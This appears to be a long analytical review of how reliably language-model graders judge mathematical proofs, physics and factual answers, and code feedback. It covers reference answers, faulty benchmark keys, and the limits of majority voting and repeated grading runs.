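The top four models' rates of agreement with experts are within about a point of each other, so the choice between them depends on which error matters more. GPT-5.2 Pro accepts the fewest flawed proofs, while Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 reject fewer sound ones.

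Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that graders apply their own standard of a good proof regardless of instructions, so better prompts will not help much. The correlations are poor evidence for this, because the experts marked the proofs only under the original scheme. A grader that followed the stricter scheme perfectly would have diverged from the experts' scores wherever a proof used a forbidden theorem. The graders' scores are better evidence. Their average for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs fell only from 0.957 to 0.926 under the stricter scheme, although the researchers found that solvers relied heavily on theorems from outside the course. But nobody knows how far the scores should have fallen, since no expert marked the proofs under that scheme.

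### How much do the experts agree with each other?

The 38% false acceptance rate is calculated as if the experts were always right, but some of their marks are debatable. On the QEDBench scale, a proof that fails to explain a minor fact should get 0.9, and one that contains an error should get 0.75. In one algebra problem, the experts gave three proofs 0.75, partly for not explaining why an isomorphism between two fields leaves every rational number unchanged. Leaving out this standard fact sounds more like a failure to explain than an error. If a grader gave one of these proofs 0.9, QEDBench would record a false acceptance. Gonzalez and colleagues found many proofs at 0.75, so borderline cases could make up a noticeable share of the 38%.

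Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90.4% between human markers who pass or fail solutions in mathematics competitions. Markers disagree more on finer scales. In their own data, two experts marked each solution from 0 to 7, giving the same mark 58% of the time and coming within one point of each other 85% of the time. GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the QEDBench experts on about 82% of verdicts under the original scheme, and that rate should therefore be compared with something nearer 90% than 100%. The comparison is rough because many of the QEDBench marks came from two or three experts, and those should be more reliable than one person's.

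GPT-5.2 Pro's errors lean towards leniency, however, which ordinary disagreement does not explain. For every 1,000 QEDBench proofs, it wrongly passed about 123 and wrongly failed about 59. There were twice as many sound proofs as flawed ones, so random disagreement with the experts would have led it to wrongly fail more proofs than it wrongly passed.

QEDBench also cannot show how well current models grade. None of its graders is newer than early 2026, and Llama 4 Maverick, which did worst, is not a reasoning model.

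### Olympiad proofs

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, introduced IMO-GradingBench, a benchmark for graders. It contains 1,000 solutions to 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and each solution has an expert's mark from 0 to 7. The grader sees only the problem and the solution, which it labels correct, almost correct, partially correct or incorrect. The four labels are about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best grader, OpenAI's o3, was right 54.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.3%.

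The same study reports a much better result for Gemini 2.5 Pro as a grader. Its average scores for 14 publicly available models correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. Luong and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the grader had a reference solution and marking guidelines in this second test, and that they averaged its scores over 30 problems, which lets many individual errors cancel out.

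The wide differences between solvers also helped. On the harder problems, the experts gave some models about 3% of the available marks and others more than 30%, and even a rough grader can put such models in the right order. Among 170 internal Google systems, the correlation was lower, at 0.87. A grader can therefore be good enough to rank solvers and still be unreliable on any single proof. The researchers found that their grader sometimes missed major logical errors or marked down correct but unusual solutions. They used human marks for all their main results on proofs.

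Grayzel used the same 1,000 solutions but gave the graders reference solutions and measured only whether they agreed with the expert on which solutions passed, meaning they earned at least 6 marks out of 7. In the sample of 200, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the expert 85.5% of the time (a kappa of 0.68), while a grader that failed everything would have agreed 71.5% of the time. Grayzel's figures imply that Opus passed 25 of the 143 flawed proofs (17%) and failed 4 of the 57 sound ones (7%).

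A false acceptance rate of 17% is less than half of GPT-5.2 Pro's 38% in QEDBench, but the difference probably has more to do with the task than with progress in models. Grayzel's graders had a reference solution, and many of the flawed solutions were worth few or no marks, whereas many flawed QEDBench proofs had a sound structure and a single gap. Rapid progress is a less likely explanation because much cheaper models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with the experts on 87.3% of all 1,000 solutions, and its results imply that it passed only about 10% of the flawed ones, although it failed about 19% of the sound ones.

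Near misses were the hardest for Grayzel's graders as well. Three inexpensive models all passed 45 solutions that the experts had failed, including 32 that the experts had marked 4 or 5. The graders could answer only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round such a solution down to 1 or up to a pass. Grayzel then had GPT-5.5, a stronger model, mark 40 of the disputed solutions without seeing the earlier grades. It agreed with the experts on 22 and with the graders on 18. The decision often depended on a convention, such as whether a solver may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The split suggests that many of these cases were close, though a second model's opinion does not show that the experts were wrong.

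Ospanov and colleagues deliberately created 48 near misses by taking correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and damaging particular steps so that each solution would lose a chosen number of marks. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-mark difference is penalised nine times as much as a one-mark difference.

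Agreement between two experts, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.76. No model grader reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best scored 0.53 without them. With both aids and a single attempt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.59 and marked slightly too low. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.45 and gave 1.35 marks too many on average, while Kimi K2.5 scored 0.20 and gave 2.24 too many. The sample of 48 solutions is small, and the errors were planted by people, so they may differ from those that solvers make. But the rest of each solution came from a correct proof, so the test does isolate the skill of noticing a local flaw in an argument that otherwise looks right.

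### Outside mathematics

Model graders do best relative to human graders on questions of taste, partly because people disagree so much about them. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews studies of chat, writing and similar tasks and concludes that strong graders agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. One of its examples is the 2023 chatbot study by Zheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4 agreed with the human consensus more often than individual raters did.

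Graders also do well when the right answer is known. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) turns a detective board game into a reasoning test. Players read about a case and answer questions in their own words, such as how the victim died. A marker gives each answer 0 to 3 depending on how much of the reference answer it contains. Five people independently marked a set of sample answers and gave the same mark 88.6% of the time.

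GPT-4.1 agreed with the human markers 86.5% of the time when it was given the solution to the case, the model answer, a marking scheme and some marked examples. Agreement rose to 87.4% in the version that Leelawat and Griffin adopted, in which GPT-4.1 first turned the examples and the model answer into a detailed marking scheme of its own. That figure may be slightly too high because the researchers picked the best of five versions using the same answers.

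GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so this kind of marking evidently does not require long reasoning. The grader only has to check whether certain known facts appear in the answer, not solve the case. Luong and colleagues found much the same with short mathematical answers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the correct answer, its verdict matched the human one on 791 of 800 solutions.

The evidence on safety tasks is less certain. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models, most of them small and openly available, on 534 items. The tasks included spotting harmful advice, personal information and successful attempts to get round a model's safety rules. GPT-4o and several open models with at least 32 billion parameters agreed closely with the human labels. But one person wrote all the labels, so it is unclear whether a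 second person would have agreed with them as closely. The researchers had to drop three OpenAI reasoning models, o1, o1-mini and o3-mini, because content filters blocked the material they were supposed to grade.

The worst results come from judging comments on code. For *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) collected 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students and had models write feedback to help the students fix them. Human experts marked each comment as valid or invalid, for example because it suggested a wrong fix or mentioned code that was not in the program. Fourteen models then judged the same comments. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid comments, but also more than 75% of the invalid ones. That false acceptance rate is about as bad as Llama 4 Maverick's in QEDBench.

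Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a grader with those rates would still agree with the experts about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that accepted every comment (92.5%). The graders also gave widely different estimates of the share of a given model's comments that were valid. For Qwen Coder Plus, the estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%, compared with the experts' 92.8%.

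Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the few reasoning models in the group, caught the largest share of invalid comments, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16.2% of the valid ones. Because valid comments were much more common, these rates imply that about four in five of the comments it rejected were valid. A teacher who used it to screen feedback would lose those valid comments and still pass on nearly half of the invalid ones.

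## Does a grader need a reference answer, and what if the reference is wrong?

On questions with a definite answer, the graders that came closest to human markers were all given the right answer. Researchers disagree about how much a grader needs it. Some think checking an answer is easier than finding it, so a grader can judge work it could not have produced. Others think a grader that cannot solve a problem cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, so it needs to be given the solution first. If they are right, graders are least reliable on the problems where people need them most.

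### How much easier is checking than solving?

The generation-verification gap is the difference between a model's ability to recognise correct answers and its ability to produce them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines it with two probabilities. Generation accuracy is the chance that a single answer is correct. Verification accuracy is the chance that an answer is correct when a verifier picks it from several candidates. The gap is positive if verification accuracy is higher.

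Suppose a solver makes eight independent attempts at each problem, each with a 30% chance of being right. At least one attempt is right 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸), so a perfect grader that picked one attempt per problem would raise accuracy from 30% to 94%. A grader that picked at random would leave accuracy at 30%, and one that tended to pick polished but wrong answers would lower it below 30%.

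Checking an answer is clearly much easier than finding one when the answer contains something that settles the matter. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that four fifth powers never add up to another fifth power. It took until 1966 for a computer search to find a counterexample, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, which anyone with a calculator can check in a minute. The same is true of a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding one may take an enormous search, but checking one only means following the route. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained small models on valid and invalid routes, and the models learned to recognise valid ones without learning to produce them.

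Sometimes only one of the two verdicts, right or wrong, is easy to establish. A single failing test shows that a program is wrong (assuming the test is right), but a hundred passing tests do not show that it is correct. Checking an answer can even be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of producing two networks that differ in structure, not just in how they are drawn. A solver can give them different numbers of links, but a grader must handle any pair a solver might submit, which is much harder.

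The two views conflict over long informal proofs. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that checking is easy because the solver has to discover every step, while the grader only has to confirm that each one is valid. That describes a proof in Lean well, because every step is written out. But an informal proof leaves steps out, and the grader has to decide whether each omission is routine or fatal, which can require proving the missing step. Small error rates also compound over a long argument. A grader that wrongly objected to 1% of sound steps, independently, would fail about 39% of sound 50-step proofs.

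*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some evidence that checking is easier even here. Three models wrote solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems, human annotators marked each step, and each model then judged its own steps. The share of steps a model judged correctly was consistently higher than the share it had written correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that graders may not need to be as strong as solvers. But the result shows only that the models judged better than they would have by approving every step, which is a low bar. A model that did that would be right about exactly the steps it had written correctly, so the two shares would be equal.

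Direct measurements of the gap are mixed. *Mind the Gap* (2024) had models check their own answers to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-1.5, the gap was about −6% when the model checked by multiple choice and about +2% when it reasoned step by step before judging. The 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions had positive gaps with both methods, so size alone doesn't explain the result. For factual questions, *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds a robust gap only for facts the model has seen a certain amount in training, which fits the ordinary difference between recalling a name and recognising it.

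### Grading questions that the grader gets wrong

A 2025 experiment tested the second view. The researchers wrote BFF-Bench, which has 160 business and finance questions, and added questions from MT-Bench, correcting the reference answers that were wrong. Five models answered the questions and graded answers to them, while human experts marked 1,200 answers for comparison. The researchers then separated the questions each grader had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table shows how closely three of the graders agreed with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

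| Grader | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Phi 4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, Phi 4 graded no better than chance on questions it had answered wrong. Using its own answer as the reference helped only when that answer was right. A human-written reference restored most of the lost agreement and improved grading more than using a stronger model did. On the questions each model had answered wrong, Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference agreed with the experts much better (0.63) than GPT-4o without one (0.30). The experiment tested both grading one answer alone and choosing between two, and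 these figures come from the format with the higher agreement. GPT-4o's agreement also dropped in the other format, from 0.46 to 0.16.

The design favors the human reference because the experts were told to mark every answer against it, even if they thought it contained a mistake. A grader that saw the reference was therefore using their standard. This can't fully explain why the reference helped, because references written by GPT-4o worked almost as well once people had confirmed that they were correct. So a developer can have a model draft the references, as long as someone competent checks them.

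A much stronger grader has the same weakness as those five, none of which is a reasoning model. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a grader of 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a particular group of devices. Software computed the reference answers from 45,441 device records. With the reference answer, Opus had a kappa of 0.98. Without it, kappa fell to 0.56, and Opus rejected 30.7% of the correct answers and accepted 11.1% of the wrong ones. Giving Opus eight passages from the scientific literature instead raised kappa only to 0.58, since eight passages can't establish a median over hundreds of devices.

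These questions favor the second view unusually strongly, because no amount of reasoning can replace the missing data. Partial evidence can also help if it bears directly on the answer. One of the graded systems answered by querying the database. Opus accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers when it saw only the question and answer, and 26.0% when it could also read the queries and their results, which let it catch mistakes such as computing a mean instead of a median. When Opus was given the correct answer, it accepted 0.8%.

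Even with the correct answer in hand, how strong a grader must be depends on the work it grades. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that small models with a marking scheme gave exam answers the same scores as the most expensive models did, and that the official answer accounted for nearly all of the scheme's value. This fits evidence that weak models judge narrow claims well. But Qwen3-14B, one of the two small graders in the solar-cell study, accepted 10.3% of wrong answers even when it had the correct ones. Without them, it accepted 45.7% and gave the top rank among six systems to one that answered from memory and was right 4.2% of the time.

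### What a reference adds when the work is a proof

A proof has no final answer that a grader can compare with a key. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, measured how much different kinds of help improve a grader's marking of proofs. Their dataset, ProofBench, contains 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. Three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each attempted every problem, and experts marked the resulting 435 proofs from 0 to 7. Two experts marked 41% of the proofs independently and came within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

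Gemini 2.5 Pro used the official solutions to write a marking scheme for each problem. The experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be reasonable and high-quality, and used them as a guide rather than a checklist. The researchers then varied what the graders could see. The table shows the average error in points and the bias, which is positive if the grader gives too many points.

| The grader sees the problem, the proof and | o3: error | o3: bias | DeepSeek-R1: error | DeepSeek-R1: bias |
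|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 1.68 | +0.92 | 2.84 | +2.58 |
| a reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 2.74 | +2.45 |
| a marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 1.30 | +0.42 |
| both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 1.36 | +0.73 |

The reference solution hardly helped DeepSeek-R1, the weaker grader, but the marking scheme cut its error by more than half. Most of the proofs were incomplete or wrong, and a solution shows one complete route to the result but not how much credit partial progress earns. With the scheme, DeepSeek-R1 also graded more accurately than o3 did without help. A scheme helps little if the grader can't apply it. Llama 3.1 70B's error fell only from 3.95 points without help to 3.19 with the scheme.

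Adding the reference solution to the scheme reduced o3's error slightly but increased it for the other five graders in the main comparison. Most of these differences are within the margin of error. Still, in the work on QED-Nano, a small model trained to write proofs, a reference proof also slightly lowered grading accuracy.

#### Why graders without help overrate poor proofs

Ma and colleagues compared o3's scores with and without the reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, o3 gave proofs worth 0 to 2 points about 1.7 points too many on average. For proofs worth 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points fewer than it did with them. The unaided grader therefore pushes scores towards the middle. It can detect that a proof makes some progress, but it can't judge how far the proof is from a full solution.

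Fluent writing makes this worse. When o3 graded a proof for a 2022 Putnam problem with help, it found that a central inequality fails for some of the numbers the problem allows, and gave the proof 1 point. Without help, it graded the proof as essentially correct and gave it 7. The researchers read the 20 proofs on which the two versions of the grader disagreed most, and 80% of them were presented in a sophisticated way but contained a fundamental error.

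The second view predicts that this happens mainly on problems the grader can't solve. Unaided o3 overscored by 1.4 points on average on problems where its own proof had earned 2 points or fewer, and it did not overscore on problems it could solve. Ma and colleagues conclude that o3 grades worse because it has trouble solving the problem. But the problems o3 failed were also hard for the other solvers, so they come with more poor proofs, which unaided o3 overrates anyway. Separating the two causes would require comparing equally poor proofs on problems that o3 can and cannot solve.

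Overrating poor proofs matters most when a strong model grades a weak model's work. The study also included proofs from two small models that averaged less than one point out of seven. DeepSeek-R1's error on these proofs was 0.75 points with the reference solution and scheme and 3.65 without them, so unaided it gave mostly worthless proofs about half marks.

Ospanov and colleagues also hid the marking schemes from their graders. Most scores stayed within roughly a point of the expert's, but the graders became much worse at ranking the attempts by quality. A developer who looked only at the average error would miss much of that harm.

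#### Changing the marking scheme

In the main experiment, the graders used the same grading schemes as the experts. Ma and colleagues also tested new schemes while keeping the reference solutions. o3's error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the new schemes from the same instructions, and to 1.20 when o3 wrote its own. With a reference solution and no scheme, the error was 1.33.

A new scheme therefore gives less than half the improvement that the original did. A difference in quality probably doesn't explain this, because the same model wrote the original schemes and one of the replacement sets from the same instructions. More likely, much of the original scheme's advantage came from matching the experts' conventions about what each step is worth. If developers let a model write the scheme and then validate the grader against experts who used that scheme, the grader will probably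 agree less with experts who didn't use it.

The experts were also not fully independent because the marking software could show them an AI-generated judgment of the proof alongside the scheme. This might have moved some of their scores closer to a model's.

#### Averaging runs and choosing the best proof

The final grader, ProofGrader, is o3 given the reference solution and marking scheme, and allowed to credit valid alternative methods. It grades each proof five times and takes the median score. Taking the median removes some random variation between runs and lowered the average error from 0.98 for a single run to 0.93. This gain is small next to the 0.7 points from the reference solution and scheme.

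ProofGrader was more useful for choosing between proofs than one might expect from those errors. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts marked all 464. Each grader then picked the proof it scored highest for each problem. The experts' marks for ProofGrader's picks averaged 4.14 points. Always choosing the proof with the highest expert mark, which Ma and colleagues call the human oracle, would have averaged 4.62. A version of o3 that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48.

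The binary grader did much worse because it cannot rank proofs that receive the same label. If it fails all 16, it cannot identify the one that got furthest, and this must happen often on hard problems. With only 29 problems the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between 4.14 and 2.48 is large. It suggests that a developer who wants to select good attempts should ask for a score, even if they only need a pass or fail in the end.

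### When the reference is wrong

A grader that trusts a wrong reference rejects correct answers. In the BFF-Bench experiment, graders given deliberately wrong references accepted few wrong answers but rejected many correct ones. Unrelated references did not have this effect, so a slightly wrong reference can be worse than an irrelevant one. GPT-4o sometimes noticed the error. When a reference swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts, GPT-4o pointed out the discrepancy and passed the correct answer. Overruling a wrong reference is useful, but a grader that does this will sometimes overrule correct references too.

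Wrong references are common enough to distort well-known benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to re-examine six of them. On four, the reviewers looked at questions where the benchmark's grader had rejected every answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a preliminary run. For each rejection, they decided whether the question or answer key was faulty, the grader had rejected a correct answer, or the model had made a mistake. On the other two, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, specialists checked the questions whether or not the model had failed them, but they couldn't count the graders' errors because they had no original verdicts on individual questions.

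| Benchmark | Faulty question or key | Grader error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 |

On the four benchmarks with complete counts, the solver was at fault in only 12 of 250 cases. One question in HLE-Physics, the physics part of the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark, asks for a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. The answer key gives −√2, which is impossible because neither quantity can be negative. The solver's answer, 2 − √2, was right, but a grader that followed the key would have rejected it.

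The reviewers may have misjudged some cases. On these four benchmarks they saw an AI-generated preliminary review of each case, which may have influenced them. Two reviewers checked 196 of the 250 cases and disagreed on 56, and in 22 of those, one of the two attributed the error to the solver. A third review settled the disagreements, but the true number of solver errors could well be higher than 12.

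#### What the corrections did to the scores

Among the three benchmarks written by experts, scores rose most on CritPt, a set of research-level problems. Specialists reviewed 56 of its 70 problems and found 21 faulty. One problem required the energy of a quantum magnet but didn't specify which of two common spin conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. The specialists repaired 19 and dropped the other two. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3% on the original benchmark and 87.5% on the 54 reviewed problems that remained.

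The faulty wording explains little of that rise. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 problems with their original wording, after the specialists had worked out their own reference solutions and Ansari and colleagues had graded the answers with their own procedure. Leaving out the other 14 problems cannot explain most of the rise either. A score of 32.3% on 70 problems means about 23 solved, and if all 23 were among the 56, the score would still be about 40%. The remaining 42 points, from about 40% to 82.6%, must come from wrong official keys, errors by the original grader or differences in how the model was run. Nobody outside the benchmark can tell how much each contributed, because the official solutions are not public.

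The rise on HLE-Physics, from 47.3% to 78.7%, needs more caution. The researchers removed 86 of the 202 questions as faulty, all from among those GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. If the model also earned nothing on them in the original test, removing them would by itself have raised the score to about 82%. The new score is therefore only as reliable as the reviewers' judgment that those questions were faulty.

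CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, provides a cleaner comparison. The specialists repaired 29 of the 30 faulty questions and kept 49 of the original 50. With the same grader, the score rose from 61.0% before the corrections to 87.2% after. Anthropic's separate correction of CritPt also supports the general finding, since its model Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version.

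Wrong reference answers lower strong solvers' scores the most. If a tenth of the references are wrong, a solver that is always right scores 90%, while one that is right half the time scores about 45%, so the measured gap between them shrinks from 50 points to about 45. Measuring a grader's agreement with the same references would not reveal the problem, because a grader that repeated every mistake in them would appear perfect.

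### When the reference is right but too narrow

A correct reference can still cause grading errors if it gives only one form of the answer. In one PHYBench problem about the tension in a rope, the solver answered P/(3√6) and the key was (√6/18)P. These are equal, but the benchmark's software compares how expressions are written, so it scored the answer zero. Most of the 95 grader errors in the physics study were of this kind, and 88 of them came from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, whose graders follow fixed rules. Model graders are usually better at recognising equivalent expressions.

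Model graders have more trouble when an answer differs from the reference in content. If the reference says that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, a grader may reject "Poland", which is less specific but true. If a question has twenty correct answers and the reference lists five, a grader may reject the other fifteen. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) finds that graders relying only on references give low scores to correct answers that the references omit. Averaging several such graders doesn't help, because they all rely on the same incomplete references.

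A grader that relies on a reference proof may mark down a valid argument that takes a different route. Experts who assessed the model-written marking schemes in Ma and colleagues' study complained that the schemes usually gave partial credit for steps in the official solution. For one Olympiad problem, a human expert's scheme instead based credit on how strong a bound the solver proved, whatever the method. A solver who proved a weaker but useful bound in an unexpected way would earn points under the human scheme and perhaps none under the model's.

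One remedy is to tell the grader to accept alternatives, but not every grader can do this well. When Ma and colleagues told o3 to follow the scheme literally and penalise deviations, its error rose from 0.96 to 1.10 and it became too harsh. The same instruction reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's error from 1.34 to 1.23, because that model had been too generous without it. A strict scheme thus keeps a weaker grader from accepting bad arguments, but also makes it reject some good ones.

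Even a flexible grader can rely on the scheme too much. ProofGrader sometimes gave high scores to proofs that had the same sections and lemmas as the scheme but rested on a false central claim. One solver's proof for a 2025 Asian Pacific olympiad problem contained several correct manipulations, then rewrote a key condition so that it appeared to hold for a range of values where it is false. The proof looked like the expected solution, and ProofGrader gave it too much credit.

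## Do repeated grading and panels of graders remove errors?

Developers often run a grader several times or let several graders vote, because a second run or another model might catch what the first one missed. Averaging removes random errors, such as a gap that the grader overlooks once but would notice the next time. It does not remove shared errors, which every run or every grader makes on the same answer. ProofGrader's errors seem to have been mostly shared, since taking the median of five runs barely improved its marks.

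### What a panel of three can achieve

Suppose three graders err independently, and each passes 40% of flawed answers and fails 10% of sound ones. Under majority voting, a flawed answer passes if at least two graders miss the flaw, and the probability of this is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or about 35%. The same formula with 0.1 in place of 0.4 gives the share of sound answers that the panel fails, about 3%.

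The panel could instead reject an answer if any grader objects. A flawed answer then passes only if all three graders miss the flaw (0.4³, or about 6%). But the panel also rejects about 27% of sound answers, because all three graders accept a sound answer only about 73% of the time (0.9³).

| Panel | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 40% | 10% |
| Three, majority vote, independent errors | 35% | 3% |
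| Three, any objection rejects, independent errors | 6% | 27% |
| Three, either rule, fully shared errors | 40% | 10% |

Majority voting mostly removes the kinds of error that graders rarely make. Even five independent graders would pass 32% of the flawed answers. If each grader misses more than half of the flaws, voting increases the share missed. Three independent graders that each passed 74.8% of flawed answers, as Llama 4 Maverick did in QEDBench, would together pass 84%. Majority voting is therefore a poor remedy for leniency, which is the main weakness of most graders.

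Rejecting an answer when any grader objects suits a developer who is filtering a weak solver's work. If only 200 of 1,000 answers are sound, one grader passes 180 sound answers and 320 flawed ones. The stricter panel passes 146 sound answers and 51 flawed ones, so it rejects 34 more sound answers and 269 more flawed ones than the single grader does.

Real graders share some errors but not all. Suppose that a quarter of flawed answers contain a flaw that no grader can detect, and that each grader independently misses 20% of the rest. Each grader then passes 40% of flawed answers. If an answer must pass all three graders, about 26% of flawed answers get through, compared with 6% if all the graders' errors were independent. Adding more graders can't bring this below 25%. If each grader also independently rejects 10% of sound answers, a panel of ten would reject 65% of them while passing almost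 as many flawed answers as a panel of three.

### Running the same grader again

Averaging helps most when a grader's marks vary a lot between runs. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) compared several graders' marks with human marks on 90 proofs. Marks from a single run of Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, an open model with 30 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.56 with the human marks. Averaging five runs raised the correlation to 0.73.

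Further runs would have raised the correlation by less. If the runs correlate with each other at ρ, the mean of k runs correlates with the human marks at r × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)), where r is the correlation for one run. The two results fit a ρ of about 0.5, which implies that the correlation with the human marks would level off at about 0.80, however many runs were averaged.

The researchers reached a correlation of 0.80 more cheaply by averaging Nemotron's five-run mean with one mark each from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached 0.74 and 0.77 alone. With only 90 proofs, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.71 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether the combination beats Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

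The same study found an error that repetition could not remove. Instead of writing a proof, some solvers repeated the problem for tens of thousands of characters. Nemotron gave such answers 7 out of 7 on all five runs and described one as a "perfect solution". The Gemini graders usually gave them 0, but the average mark was still above 2, more than a typical genuine attempt earned. The 90 validation proofs included no empty answers, so the validation could not have revealed this error. Mahdavi and colleagues added a rule that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro's mark alone if Nemotron's mark is the highest and the three marks span at least four points. The rule changed 53 of 7,199 marks. They accepted that it also lowered the correlation on the validation proofs to 0.77.

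Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how often repeated runs share their errors. They ran each model several times at temperature 0.7 on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead graders. The error correlation, which is 1 if all runs err on the same pairs, was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

More votes therefore changed accuracy little. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was right less than half the time, and five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. The results across all the single-model juries are more convincing. On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, while predictions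 that used the measured correlation were off by 0.8. The predictions that used the correlation had some advantage, because Yang and colleagues estimated it from the same votes they used to test the predictions.

### Rejecting on any objection

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested the stricter rule on proofs. They argue that checking a proof is mainly a search for errors, so one run that finds an error should outweigh several that do not. On IMO-GradingBench, adding runs steadily improved the result under this pessimistic rule but hardly changed it under majority voting.

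Their best version also changes what each run reads. The grader first checks the whole proof, then each half separately, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. Obviously bad proofs therefore need few runs, while proofs that pass the early checks are read more closely. On all 1,000 solutions, this lowered GPT-5-mini's false acceptance rate from about 34% to 18% and raised its false rejection rate from 8% to 15%.

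Three independent passes with GPT-5-mini's original error rates would have given about 4% and 23%. The comparison is rough because reading a quarter of a proof is a different task from reading all of it, but both differences are consistent with the passes sharing errors. Passes that tend to miss the same flaws accept more flawed proofs than independent passes would, and passes that tend to object to the same sound proofs reject fewer of them.

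Some of the additional rejections were probably correct. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that were officially labelled sound but that GPT-5-mini had rejected. They found a critical error in 10, a minor error in six, and a baseless objection in four. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. The pessimistic rule works only with graders whose objections are usually real, because a single false objection is enough to reject a good proof. The researchers judged these cases themselves, which may have favoured their method, but that cannot explain the difference between the two models.

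### How many independent opinions does a panel contain?

Using different models instead of repeated runs should make errors less alike. A common way to measure the benefit is the effective number of independent graders:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of graders and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten graders count as ten independent graders if ρ is 0, but as only one if ρ is 1. As the panel grows, the effective number of independent graders approaches 1 ÷ ρ, so with a correlation of 0.4, no panel is equivalent to more than 2.5 independent graders.

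*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91% of the time, but with independent errors it would have been right almost always.

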